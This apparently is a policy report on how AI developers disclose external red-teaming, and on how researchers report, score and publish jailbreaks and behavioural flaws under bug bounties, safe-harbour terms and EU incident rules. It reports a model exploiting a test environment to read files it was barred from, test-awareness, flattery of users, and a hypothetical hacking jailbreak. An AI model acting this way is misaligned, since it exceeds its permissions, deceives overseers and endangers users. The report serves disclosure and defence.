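The broadest comparison of external testing comes from the Future of Life Institute, which examined eight companies in November 2025. It used published documents and each company's survey answers to record who tested the company's leading model before release, with what access, for how long and on what terms.

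Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai described some external testing. The institute found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

The table shows the answers for three American companies and for Z.ai, whose GLM-4.6 anyone can download. It covers seven of the ten questions because the comparison examined only the conditions of testing, not definitions of success, results or retests. "Not stated" means the institute recorded no answer. All four models are now old, but the table shows how differently companies described the same activity.

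| Question | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Z.ai, GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Nine named organisations | Outside organisations, unnamed | A research academy under China's industry ministry |
| Who paid? | Not stated | Not stated | Google DeepMind paid for testers' time | Not stated |
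| Which version? | Early snapshots | Early versions and launch candidates | A preview version | Not stated |
| Fullest access? | Through an interface; filter settings not stated | Helpful-only model | Filters switched off | Helpful-only model |
| Longest test? | Not stated | Two to three weeks | Three to five weeks | Not stated |
| How much effort? | Not stated | Not stated | Higher query limits than customers get | No query limits |
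| Could testers publish? | After company review | Freely, for tests of the released model; with approval, for earlier tests | Not stated; Google's staff wrote the reports | Freely, after release |

Z.ai and xAI described their testing terms in survey responses, and xAI did not name its testers, so outsiders cannot ask them about their work as they could ask the UK AI Security Institute or Apollo Research about Sonnet 4.5. Going by the table alone, Z.ai gave its testers better terms than Anthropic did, with a model that answers any request, no query limits and freedom to publish. xAI also reported generous terms, with a helpful-only model and more than five weeks of access, longer than any other company reported.

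The institute also recorded when testing took place relative to the company's own use of the model. OpenAI's external testers finished after its staff had begun using GPT-5 widely, whereas xAI and Z.ai reported finishing external testing before their staff did so with their models. The timing may matter little for a chatbot, but an agent that can edit a company's code or reach its servers could cause harm as soon as staff start using it, so a test completed just before the public launch comes too late to prevent some of the harm.

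"Not stated" can mean several things. For example, the institute has no entry for who paid OpenAI's testers, although OpenAI offers payment to all its third-party assessors. A company may also have tested thoroughly without telling anyone. Outsiders can also test DeepSeek R1 or Llama 4 without an invitation because the weights are public, but usually only after release.

### Fuller reports can describe weaker tests

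One developer might publish 40 pages about 500 single questions, with every prompt category, score and grader setting, while another writes two paragraphs about a government institute that spent a month attacking its model with the filters off. The first developer would score higher on any transparency index, but the second developer's test may have been much harder. Readers can use the ten questions to tell which test was harder only if the second developer answers them.

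Comparisons of documents have this limit even when researchers do them carefully. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' practices with the Code's measures. Such a mapping can show that a company has described a practice included in the Code, but not how well the company carries it out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a companion to the comparison of external testing, gives more detail on method. For OpenAI's biology tests, for example, it records how the company tried to draw out the model's abilities, whether it had human scores for comparison and what it measured. Those details help a reader spot a weak test, but someone still has to judge them.

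Disclosed failures in a card are especially easy to misread. Ranking developers by how few failures they disclose rewards those that test least. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a weakness in an outside partner's test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and reported it for transparency. A company whose testers never looked for such behaviour would have a cleaner card.

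The same few organisations also appear in many system cards. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5.2, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 and, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists Apollo Research. This overlap makes comparisons somewhat easier, since one team can apply the same method to competing models, but a blind spot in one institute's methods could affect most of the industry at once.

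### The Code's standard of rigour

The Code of Practice calls for evaluations of systemic risk to meet the ordinary scientific standards of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is true of the test itself and does not come from a mistake in the set-up. It has external validity if it predicts what happens outside the test. It is reproducible if another team can follow the same method and get a consistent result.

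The full assessment before release must meet the standard, but Samwald and colleagues exempt "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests that a developer repeats at chosen points while it trains and sells a model. So a reader should check which kind of test a number comes from.

Judged by this standard, SecureBio's finding about refusals does well on internal validity. The versions shared the same underlying model and differed only in their safeguards, so the safeguards must explain why some refused and others did not. Earlier models had refused all such requests with their filters off, which suggests that the test could detect refusals. However, the early version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio did not count this as a refusal, because the help could still transfer to a dangerous sequence. Someone who counted it as partly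 safe behaviour would give the same outputs a better score.

OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If that affected the result, it probably made the model more cautious. So the 2.1% is hard to dismiss as a product of the test, and the later 100% is a little more suspect.

The result has limited external validity. It helps predict what could happen if someone got past the filters, but not how the model would behave for ordinary customers, whose version refused every request throughout. It also covers only one task, and OpenAI knew which task had exposed the problem when it supplied the update, so perfect refusals on the same test don't show that the model would refuse other dangerous biology requests. SecureBio tests this more broadly with BioTIER, which also includes harmless questions. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found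 that the earlier model refused 66% of BioTIER's high-risk requests and answered 99% of the safe ones, while the best models refused over 90% of the high-risk ones.

Reproducibility is the weakest of the three, mostly for good reasons. The early version was never on sale, so the public can't repeat the test, and publishing every task would help the people the test is designed to stop. But SecureBio publishes its methods and limitations in a technical report. Another evaluator could check the result if OpenAI gave it the same version, and a regulator that doubted the finding could ask for such a check.

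### Why developers' reports differ so much

Lack of money doesn't fully explain why some developers don't describe external testing. In the 2025 comparison, Z.ai described external testing, but Meta and Alibaba, which are far larger, did not. Cost probably affects the depth of testing more than its disclosure, since running a trial with dozens of biologists costs far more than writing a few paragraphs about who ran it.

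Competition can limit the time available for testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 just 69 days after publishing its card for Mythos 5.1, and GPT-6.2 followed GPT-6 Astra by 75 days. Twenty business days of external testing take four weeks, or about 40% of such a cycle, not counting fixes and retesting. A developer that waits for every result may lose customers to one that doesn't. But frequent releases aren't necessarily a sign of poor testing, because a small update may need only a repeat of the most important tests.

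Different products also call for different tests. A company that releases its weights should focus most on what the model can do after an attacker removes its safeguards, because filters on the company's servers don't cover copies run elsewhere. A company that sells a browsing agent needs extensive prompt-injection tests. Anthropic, for example, reported both external red teaming and a live bug bounty for prompt injection in a June 2026 card. But product differences can't explain why one company names its testers and another doesn't.

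Developers most often cite secrecy as their reason for not publishing more, and the reason is partly convincing. A detailed account of a successful jailbreak could help the next attacker. Test questions lose their value once they leak into training data, and evaluators need to protect their own methods. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they neither logged nor kept external testers' inputs and outputs, which protects the testers' intellectual property but leaves the developers with less to publish.

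None of this justifies silence on most of the ten questions. An attacker gains nothing from learning who paid the testers, how many days they had, how many attempts they made or whether the developer retested its fixes. Testers' names could occasionally be sensitive, for instance if a government body is working with classified material. Even then, the developer could describe the type of organisation and its qualifications. Developers have a slightly better case for withholding the definition of success, because a detailed scoring guide for weapons questions might reveal which details matter, but they could still publish the threshold.

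Regulation and the lack of an agreed format probably explain much of the rest. In the 2025 comparison, all four companies that had signed the Code's safety chapter (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) described external testing, while Meta, which had declined to sign, did not. The sample is tiny, and companies that already used external testers may have found it easier to sign. Still, the Code gives signatories a reason to arrange such tests. It does not give them a common template for public reporting, so each company chooses its own headings, units and level of detail.

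### Formal standards for AI red teaming

Several bodies have standardised parts of red teaming. NIST has defined the term, the International Network has issued guidance on automated evaluations, and the AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluators. SecureBio's technical report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review against AEF-1, so readers can check the test conditions point by point.

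A team could satisfy AEF-1 and still be bad at breaking models. A standard for the attacks themselves is harder to write. Developers would train their models against any particular jailbreaks it prescribed, which would soon make the test worthless. If it required only a certain number of attempts, a tester could send thousands of trivial variations. Skill is also difficult to certify, though FAR.AI's results showed how much it matters.

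A reporting standard would avoid most of these problems. It could require developers to state the model version, the testers' time and access, the number of attempts, the definition of success and the grader's error rate, while leaving the choice of attacks to the testers. Developers could still run weak tests, but readers would be able to see that the tests were weak. Readers could also compare a developer's cards from one release to the next, which is often more useful than comparing two companies with different products.

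ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, began work on a red-teaming specification as part of their 42119 series on testing AI. The specification could carry legal weight in Europe. Samwald and colleagues note in the Code's recitals that developers may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover the safety chapter's provisions. A strict red-teaming standard would then give the AI Office specific requirements to check, but developers could easily appear to comply with a vague one.

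## Reporting a flaw to the developer

Testers under contract know whom to tell about a flaw, but an outside researcher has to work out who wants to hear about it, what to send, how long to wait and whether the company might sue. For example, a researcher using ordinary accounts might find a universal jailbreak that makes three developers' chat assistants help with hacking. This example illustrates the whole process, which differs somewhat for behavioural flaws and for models that anyone can download.

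### Preserving the evidence

Evidence can become useless quickly, because a developer may replace a model at any time. The researcher should record full transcripts, the time of each attempt, the exact model version, and whether the session ran through the developer's website, its programming interface or another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details to fix a flaw, along with the user's location, because it affects which laws apply. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The researcher should also keep the failed attempts, which are needed to calculate a success rate.

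Some evidence is unsafe to keep. If a flaw exposes other people's data, Anthropic asks researchers not to retain it and to mention any accidental access in their report. Child sexual abuse material is more serious because possessing or submitting it can be a crime, even when it documents a flaw. A researcher whose test produces such material should stop testing and contact the authorities that handle it. Few reporting systems explain this. The FLARE-AI tool opens with a question about such material and directs anyone reporting it to those authorities instead of accepting the report.

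### Judging severity

Developers and governments have no agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak is, and in June 2026 this caused a public dispute. Researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, but US officials took it seriously enough to restrict access to the model. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

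Anthropic published an early draft, which covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers add up scores on four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
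- Ease of weaponisation: how much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak stays at CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had led a model to discover Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the vulnerability. If the capability gain is above zero, reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

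An outsider can estimate breadth fairly well by trying many requests, but judging capability gain takes expertise in hacking. Discoverability depends on what the reporter does next. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero, while a published one gets the maximum. The reporter should therefore treat the developer's score as a measure of the current danger, which publication could increase.

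The draft also has no separate score for the number of developers affected. The coordination centre CERT/CC took this number into account in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). It considered each jailbreak low in severity on its own, but warned that the risk was higher because both worked on many services.

Most of Anthropic's questions make little sense for a behavioural flaw such as flattery, which can do harm without anyone exploiting it. A report can instead describe who the flaw might harm, how badly, how often and whether they could recover.

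### Writing the report

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 researchers that Longpre and Appel summarise, proposes a standard flaw report. The report would include the system, the relevant times, a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policy it violates, and tags to help the developer set priorities. For flaws in a model's outputs, it would also include how often they occur. The table fills in these fields for the hypothetical jailbreak and adds the researcher's publication plans.

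| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Assistant's name and model version; used through the website, from Ireland |
| Times | First success on 28 December 2026; most recent on 3 January 2027 |
| Description | One method unlocks help with hacking that the assistant normally refuses |
| Reproduction | Full transcripts and settings, in a confidential attachment |
| Frequency | Worked on 16 of 20 requests; 41 of 60 attempts succeeded |
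| Policy violated | The developer's ban on helping with cyberattacks |
| Priority tags | Criminals could use it; no known harm yet; two other developers affected |
| Publication plans | Not yet public; planned for 18 February 2027 |

Organisations that receive reports say they need the last entry to set priorities, but Longpre and colleagues found that only two of 12 forms asked for it. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Long forms make flaws easier to investigate but discourage people from reporting them.

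FLARE-AI, published in 2026, implements the standard report. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all, but reporters see only the relevant ones. Fields about attackers, for example, appear only if the reporter thinks someone could misuse the flaw. Security researchers tried prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and their feedback led to changes. Its designers have not yet measured whether it increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs.

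### Broader programmes and a centre for shared flaws

Under the 2025 proposals, developers would also set up flaw reporting programmes. Many AI bug bounties cover only security, but these programmes would also accept reports of flaws in safety and trustworthiness. Researchers could report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer reproduced and fixed the problem, which a plain email address does not allow. Developers would publish their rules for testing and protect researchers from liability if they followed those rules. They could also pay bounties for flaws.

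For flaws that affect several companies, the researchers proposed an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to everyone who needed it, including developers, businesses that build on their models, hosting services and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set a publication date and help handle requests for more time. The researcher with the three-way jailbreak would then have to file only one report.

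CERT/CC's 2025 case shows why this would help. One of the two jailbreaks affected eight services. CERT/CC notified most of the developers in its record on 6 March, but Meta only on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so most developers had 50 days' notice and X had 17. Six of the seven developers in the record, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave no statement, although CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had changed their services.

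Developers could also tell each other about shared flaws. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for this when large language models were less capable. But Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, asks researchers who find a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each company separately.

Parts of the proposed centre now exist. FLARE-AI can distribute a report, and CERT/CC can coordinate a case. But FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, so it cannot follow up with a developer that hasn't replied or set a shared publication date. CNAS suggested that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent service to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on other companies' models. The agencies would also authorise publication, which could make some independent researchers reluctant to use the service.

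### What four developers accept and pay for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run bounty programmes, but none is as broad as the 2025 proposals called for. The table also includes DeepSeek's reply in the CERT/CC case, which shows how the company classified a jailbreak.

| Programme or reply | In scope | Jailbreaks and behavioural flaws | Top reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security bounty | Infrastructure and code | No; researchers may email them | Varies | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
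| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Answers about biological threats | Universal jailbreaks only | $35,000 | Only with permission, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks no; some other flaws case by case | $7,500 | No terms in the announcement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 biology bounty (applications April–June 2026) | Five biology questions | Universal jailbreaks only | $25,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
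| Google, AI bounty | Harmful actions by AI products, data leaks, model theft | No | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Allowed |
| DeepSeek, 2025 reply | Not stated | Called the finding a jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability | None mentioned | Not mentioned |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives the terms of the company's biology bounty. OpenAI (2026) announced its safety bounty in March, and *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the maximum payment. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* give different maximums for Google's bounty, probably because only TechRadar counted bonuses. Google had already paid researchers more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products.

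The hypothetical hacking jailbreak falls outside all the bounties in the table. Anthropic has a separate HackerOne programme for hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5, but OpenAI and Google exclude ordinary jailbreaks. A report of a chatbot encouraging a user's delusion would rarely qualify either. OpenAI may reward other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but flattery seldom has such a fix.

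Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. These are practical reasons for not paying for every jailbreak, but weaker reasons for not investigating one, because a criminal can use their own session to get instructions for attacking somebody else.

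OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a report of agent hijacking only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold spares the company from investigating flukes, but *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it far too high. A web page that hijacks 10% of visiting agents would not qualify, even though it would hijack about 1,000 in 10,000 visits. When the post appeared, OpenAI had rewarded six reports, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250. Outsiders cannot tell whether these figures are low because few people found serious flaws or because the company rejected useful reports.

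Finding the right channel takes some work. Anthropic's security policies have given two different email addresses for reporting jailbreaks. The company also has a public form for universal jailbreaks involving biological threats and the HackerOne programme for Fable 5, while an older HackerOne programme no longer accepts reports. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers did not know about Anthropic's and OpenAI's channels. A researcher who is unsure can contact CERT/CC, or send the developer a short message without dangerous details, asking where to send the full report.

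Researchers who want to publish should read the terms before applying for a bounty. Members of Anthropic's biology programme may disclose little beyond the programme's existence and their membership in it, though Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. A $35,000 reward may justify that restriction for a professional bug hunter, but not for an academic who needs to publish the finding.

### Legal exposure and safe harbour

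Testing a chatbot can breach the company's terms of service even if it harms nobody. Longpre and Appel point out that bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" could cover ordinary research methods. The company could sue the researcher or close their account, which might end the project. According to an MIT paper quoted in MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*, AI companies' terms and enforcement discourage good-faith safety testing.

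In the United States, researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the act. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who tests whether a chatbot flatters delusional users, for example, may not count as a security researcher. The policy also does not prevent a company from suing a researcher.

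Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that, before the current disputes over AI, the institute had long sought a safe harbour for researchers and journalists who study online platforms. The 2025 proposals extended the idea to AI safety and trustworthiness, and asked developers not to take legal action unless they had evidence that a researcher had broken their testing rules.

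HackerOne's 2026 *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* is standard wording that companies can adopt to protect good-faith research on their own systems. A company that adopts it waives, to a limited extent, any terms of service that would interfere with the research. It also promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else sues, the company will, on request, take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith. The researcher must design the tests to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve safety or security. Researchers may lose protection for conduct such as demanding payment before revealing a flaw.

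The statement binds only companies that adopt it. If the hypothetical jailbreak works on three assistants, a promise from one developer does not protect the researcher from the other two. Anthropic has its own safe harbour for security research, but it alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith.

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI in seven US states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None created a new offence for researchers, but none gave a safe harbour for authorised security research with an advanced model. Disclose.io worries that developers with a duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will refuse more legitimate requests, though it presents this as an inference. But Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access, so a test that the system's owner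 has approved does not count as one.

The EU's Code of Practice offers firmer protection to a narrower group. Developers that sign its safety chapter may not retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

- They do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, unless the developer expressly allows it.
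- They do not deliberately access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what is necessary, do not share it and delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They do not deliberately use their access in ways that significantly endanger public safety or security.
- They do not use findings to threaten the developer, its users or other businesses in the supply chain. Publishing under a policy and timetable agreed in advance does not count as a threat.
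- They follow the developer's public disclosure procedure, which may not normally hold up publication beyond the Code's 30 business days.

The ban on technical retaliation matters because a developer can stop research by closing an account, without suing. But a hobbyist with an ordinary account may not count as an independent external evaluator. In its public security policy, Anthropic tells researchers to wait for its written confirmation before publishing and sets no time limit. An evaluator covered by the Code could invoke the 30-day limit, but other researchers might have to negotiate.

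### Whether developers should hear first about behavioural flaws

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, treats security vulnerabilities differently from behavioural flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* took effect in August 2026 and follows a requirement of the AEF-1 standard. Under the policy, Transluce generally gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities. If the system is already public, Transluce will usually wait no more than 60 days before publishing, but it may agree to a longer delay if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

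Transluce's policy defines a security vulnerability as a flaw that is reproducible, is widely agreed to be undesirable, gives malicious people meaningful help in causing concrete harm soon, and has a specific, feasible fix. The policy includes universal jailbreaks and other severe safeguard failures, but classes most other safeguard weaknesses as behavioural flaws, along with flattery, manipulation and harm to users' mental health. The requirement for a fix makes the boundary unclear, because some universal jailbreaks have no specific fix. If criminals could use a jailbreak, it seems safer to give the developer notice even if it can only make the attack less reliable.

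For behavioural flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to tell the developer first. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer would probably make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

The argument for advance notice is strongest when the developer can act quickly. If an evaluator finds that an assistant gives worse answers in a crisis after a recent update, the developer might restore the old version within days. The developer might also find that the evaluator used a discontinued version or misread a setting, and so prevent a misleading public warning. Publishing the details of some behavioural flaws could also help people with bad intentions, such as an abuser who reads how to make a companion chatbot manipulate a child.

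Keeping a behavioural flaw secret often protects nobody. If an assistant encourages delusions, the people at risk are already using it, and their families might choose a safer product if they knew. The developer may have no reliable fix for months. Advance notice also gives the developer time to train the model on the evaluator's examples, so that by publication the assistant passes those tests but still fails in similar conversations.

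A sensible default would be to give the developer about a week to correct factual errors, but no power to stop publication. The evaluator could wait longer if a fix is close or the details would help people abuse the flaw, and publish sooner if users are in immediate danger. A company that has retaliated against researchers has a weaker claim to advance notice. Transluce may give none to such companies, or to those without a reasonable disclosure policy that includes safe harbour.

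### A calendar for three developers

The hypothetical researcher reports the universal jailbreak to all three developers on Monday 4 January 2027. The table shows several possible deadlines, ignoring public holidays.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 4 January | The researcher sends three reports, asks CERT/CC to coordinate and proposes 18 February for publication |
| Thursday 7 January | Three business days have passed, the time in which Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports |
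| Monday 18 January | The researcher asks each developer for progress and tries another channel if one has not replied |
| Monday 15 February | The Code's 30 business days end |
| Thursday 18 February | CERT/CC's usual 45 days end |
| Friday 5 March | Transluce's usual maximum of 60 days ends |

These deadlines apply to different people. The Code limits how long a signatory can delay a protected evaluator, and does not require an unaffiliated researcher to wait. CERT/CC's deadline applies if CERT/CC coordinates the case, and Transluce's applies to flaws Transluce finds. The proposed date of 18 February falls after the Code's limit and leaves 15 days for an extension before 5 March.

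Reporting to everyone on the same day keeps the deadlines aligned. If the third developer did not receive the report until 18 January, its 30 business days would run until 1 March, and publishing on 18 February would leave it less time than the Code allows.

Even if the developers start at the same time, they will probably finish at different times. Suppose one fixes the flaw by 25 January and another by 12 February, while the third asks for an extension until 10 March. Publishing the method when the first developer is ready would expose the other two companies' customers, but waiting indefinitely for the slowest would leave businesses unaware of a risk they could reduce with their own filters. The researcher could publish a warning on 18 February with the affected products, success rates and state of the repairs, but keep the method private until the third developer has finished. If someone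 else posts the jailbreak in January, secrecy loses most of its value and the researcher should publish the warning at once.

Waiting may also become riskier as AI makes it easier for several people to find the same flaw. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) gives this as the reason Anthropic is shortening its deadline, from 2027, for serious vulnerabilities it finds in other organisations' software. A 30-day deadline counted from 4 January would end on 3 February. AI companies could reasonably face similar deadlines for serious flaws in their own products, although jailbreaks are often harder to fix than ordinary bugs.

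### Checking the fix and publishing

A developer's statement that it has resolved a flaw is not enough evidence that the fix works. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, reports a researcher's complaint that a jailbreak still worked on Claude with the same prompts after Anthropic had marked it "resolved". The researcher also said Anthropic had not replied to later messages. The jailbreak has the same name as one in CERT/CC's 2025 notice. This is one person's account. The original fix may also have worked for a time, because a jailbreak may return when a developer updates its model.

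The hypothetical researcher should repeat the original 60 attempts after each fix. If none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 5%. The researcher should also try variations that the developer has never seen, because a filter might block only the submitted wording. Transluce sometimes withholds part of its attack set for this purpose, but gives the developer enough examples to reproduce the flaw.

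If the fix fails, the researcher should send the developer the new results and say whether the publication date has changed. The developer may need a short extension if the fix almost works, but failing to reply is a poor reason to grant one. If the flaw has already caused serious harm, the developer may also have to report it to public authorities.

The published account should give the affected versions, the success rate, the number of attempts and the results of the retest. CERT/CC's notices also show when it contacted each developer and what the developer replied, so readers can see who had time to respond. The public version rarely needs to include the exact prompts for a universal jailbreak. The researcher can share them privately with other affected developers or with a trusted evaluator who can confirm the finding.

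### When anyone can download the model

If one of the three developers has released its model's weights, no fix will reach the copies people already have. Advance notice is still useful, because companies that host the model can add filters or switch to the new version before publication. Transluce may notify those companies as well as the developer.

Delaying publication does not protect old copies of a model, which remain just as vulnerable. The researcher therefore has to decide how much to publish as well as when. Transluce may permanently withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially if no feasible patch exists. A warning could instead name the affected versions and the kind of harm, and recommend protections that businesses can add themselves. The researcher can usually publish more about a behavioural flaw, since users need to recognise the problem and attackers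 gain little from the details.

Withholding the method prevents other researchers from checking the result or testing whether the new version is safer. Giving it to a few evaluators under a confidentiality agreement would partly solve this problem. Publishing the method might add little to the danger from the downloadable model, because a skilled attacker can already remove that model's safeguards by fine-tuning. But the method also works on the other two developers' assistants, whose safeguards attackers cannot simply remove, so publishing it could do more harm there.

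## Reporting to the AI Office and other European Union authorities

A developer that learns of a flaw may have to report it to a public authority as well as fix it. For general-purpose models in the EU, that authority is usually the European Commission's AI Office, the only body that enforces the AI Act's rules for these models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Findings reach the office in two documents. Test results go into the Model Report, which a developer that has signed the Code of Practice must supply by the time it releases a model and update afterwards. Harm goes into a serious-incident report, which is due within days. Most red-team findings have caused no known harm, so the office will see them only in the Model Report unless the developer volunteers them separately.

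### Test results and the Model Report

The Code requires the Model Report, so a developer that has not signed the Code must demonstrate compliance with Article 55 in another way. It must still keep technical documentation for the AI Office.

Samwald and colleagues allow one exception to the release-day deadline, which lets a developer submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The developer must then send an interim version without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and describing anything that materially changes the wider risk picture. The office may therefore receive the detailed test results three weeks after the model's public release.

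The full report should answer most of the ten questions that system cards often leave open. The developer must include every evaluation result that matters for understanding the model's systemic risks, and explain how testers ran and scored each test and tried to bring out the model's abilities. The developer must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection makes it harder to send only the most flattering transcripts.

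The developer also describes the access and resources its testers had, although external evaluators can send this information directly to the AI Office instead. The developer attaches any available reports from those evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or justifies not having used external evaluators.

Developers may redact only what national security law requires them to withhold. Signatories give the public much less, publishing a summary without commercial secrets or details that would weaken safeguards, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Model Report is limited to systemic risks, so a red team's findings about poor crisis referrals or missing parental alerts may never appear in it.

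### Harm and the serious-incident report

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", but gives no number of days. Commitment 9 of the Code does, and the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights.
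- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was directly or indirectly involved, which may be long after the event. The developer can't wait for proof, because a reasonably likely suspicion of involvement is enough. The Code sets this period in "days" but uses "business days" elsewhere, so weekends appear to count.

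While an incident remains unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. For example, if a developer learns on 3 March 2027 that its assistant helped an attacker break into a hospital, the first report is due by 8 March and the first update by 5 April. If the developer resolves the incident on 22 April, the final report is due by 21 June.

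These deadlines bind only signatories. Other developers have to work out for themselves what "undue delay" means, though the Code's deadlines are an obvious benchmark.

### What the incident report contains

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The template has the nine items listed in the Code. The law firm act legal sets out these items in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The table uses invented details to fill them in for the successful hospital attack in this report's first example.

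| Item | Example entry | When due |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | 26–28 February 2027 | First report |
| Harm and victims | Admissions system down for two days; patients missed urgent treatment | First report |
| Chain of events | A stranger posted a jailbreak; the attacker used it to prepare the intrusion | First report |
| Model involved | Name and version | First report |
| Evidence of its involvement | Conversation logs that match the attacker's methods | First report |
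| Developer's response | Closed the account and added a filter | First report |
| Recommendations to authorities | Warn other hospitals | First report |
| Root cause | The inputs and outputs, and why the safeguards failed | Final report at the latest |
| Related patterns | A failed attack on another hospital in January | Final report at the latest |

If the developer doesn't yet know something, it records that and sends the report anyway. According to act legal, the template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so the developer should write this at the top. The developer must keep the underlying records for at least five years.

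The developer writes the root-cause analysis itself. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that EU rules do not require an independent external investigation. Unless the AI Office investigates, the developer may therefore be the only source for why its safeguards failed.

### Where four findings go

The same hacking jailbreak can end up in either document or in both, depending on when somebody finds it and what happens next.

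| Finding | Document | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak found before release | Model Report | Release day |
| Same jailbreak found after release, no known harm | Updated Model Report, if the flaw is serious enough | A "reasonable" time |
| Near miss: a hospital's defences stop the attack | Updated Model Report, on the same condition | A "reasonable" time |
| Jailbreak used in a successful breach | Serious-incident report, and probably an updated Model Report | Five days for the first incident report |

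If the jailbreak is found before release, the developer should include it in the report as a test result, even after fixing it. The jailbreak bears on cyber offence, one of the Code's four specified risks, and the report must cover the limitations of the safeguards as well as their strengths. The developer may not release the model until it has judged the remaining risk acceptable.

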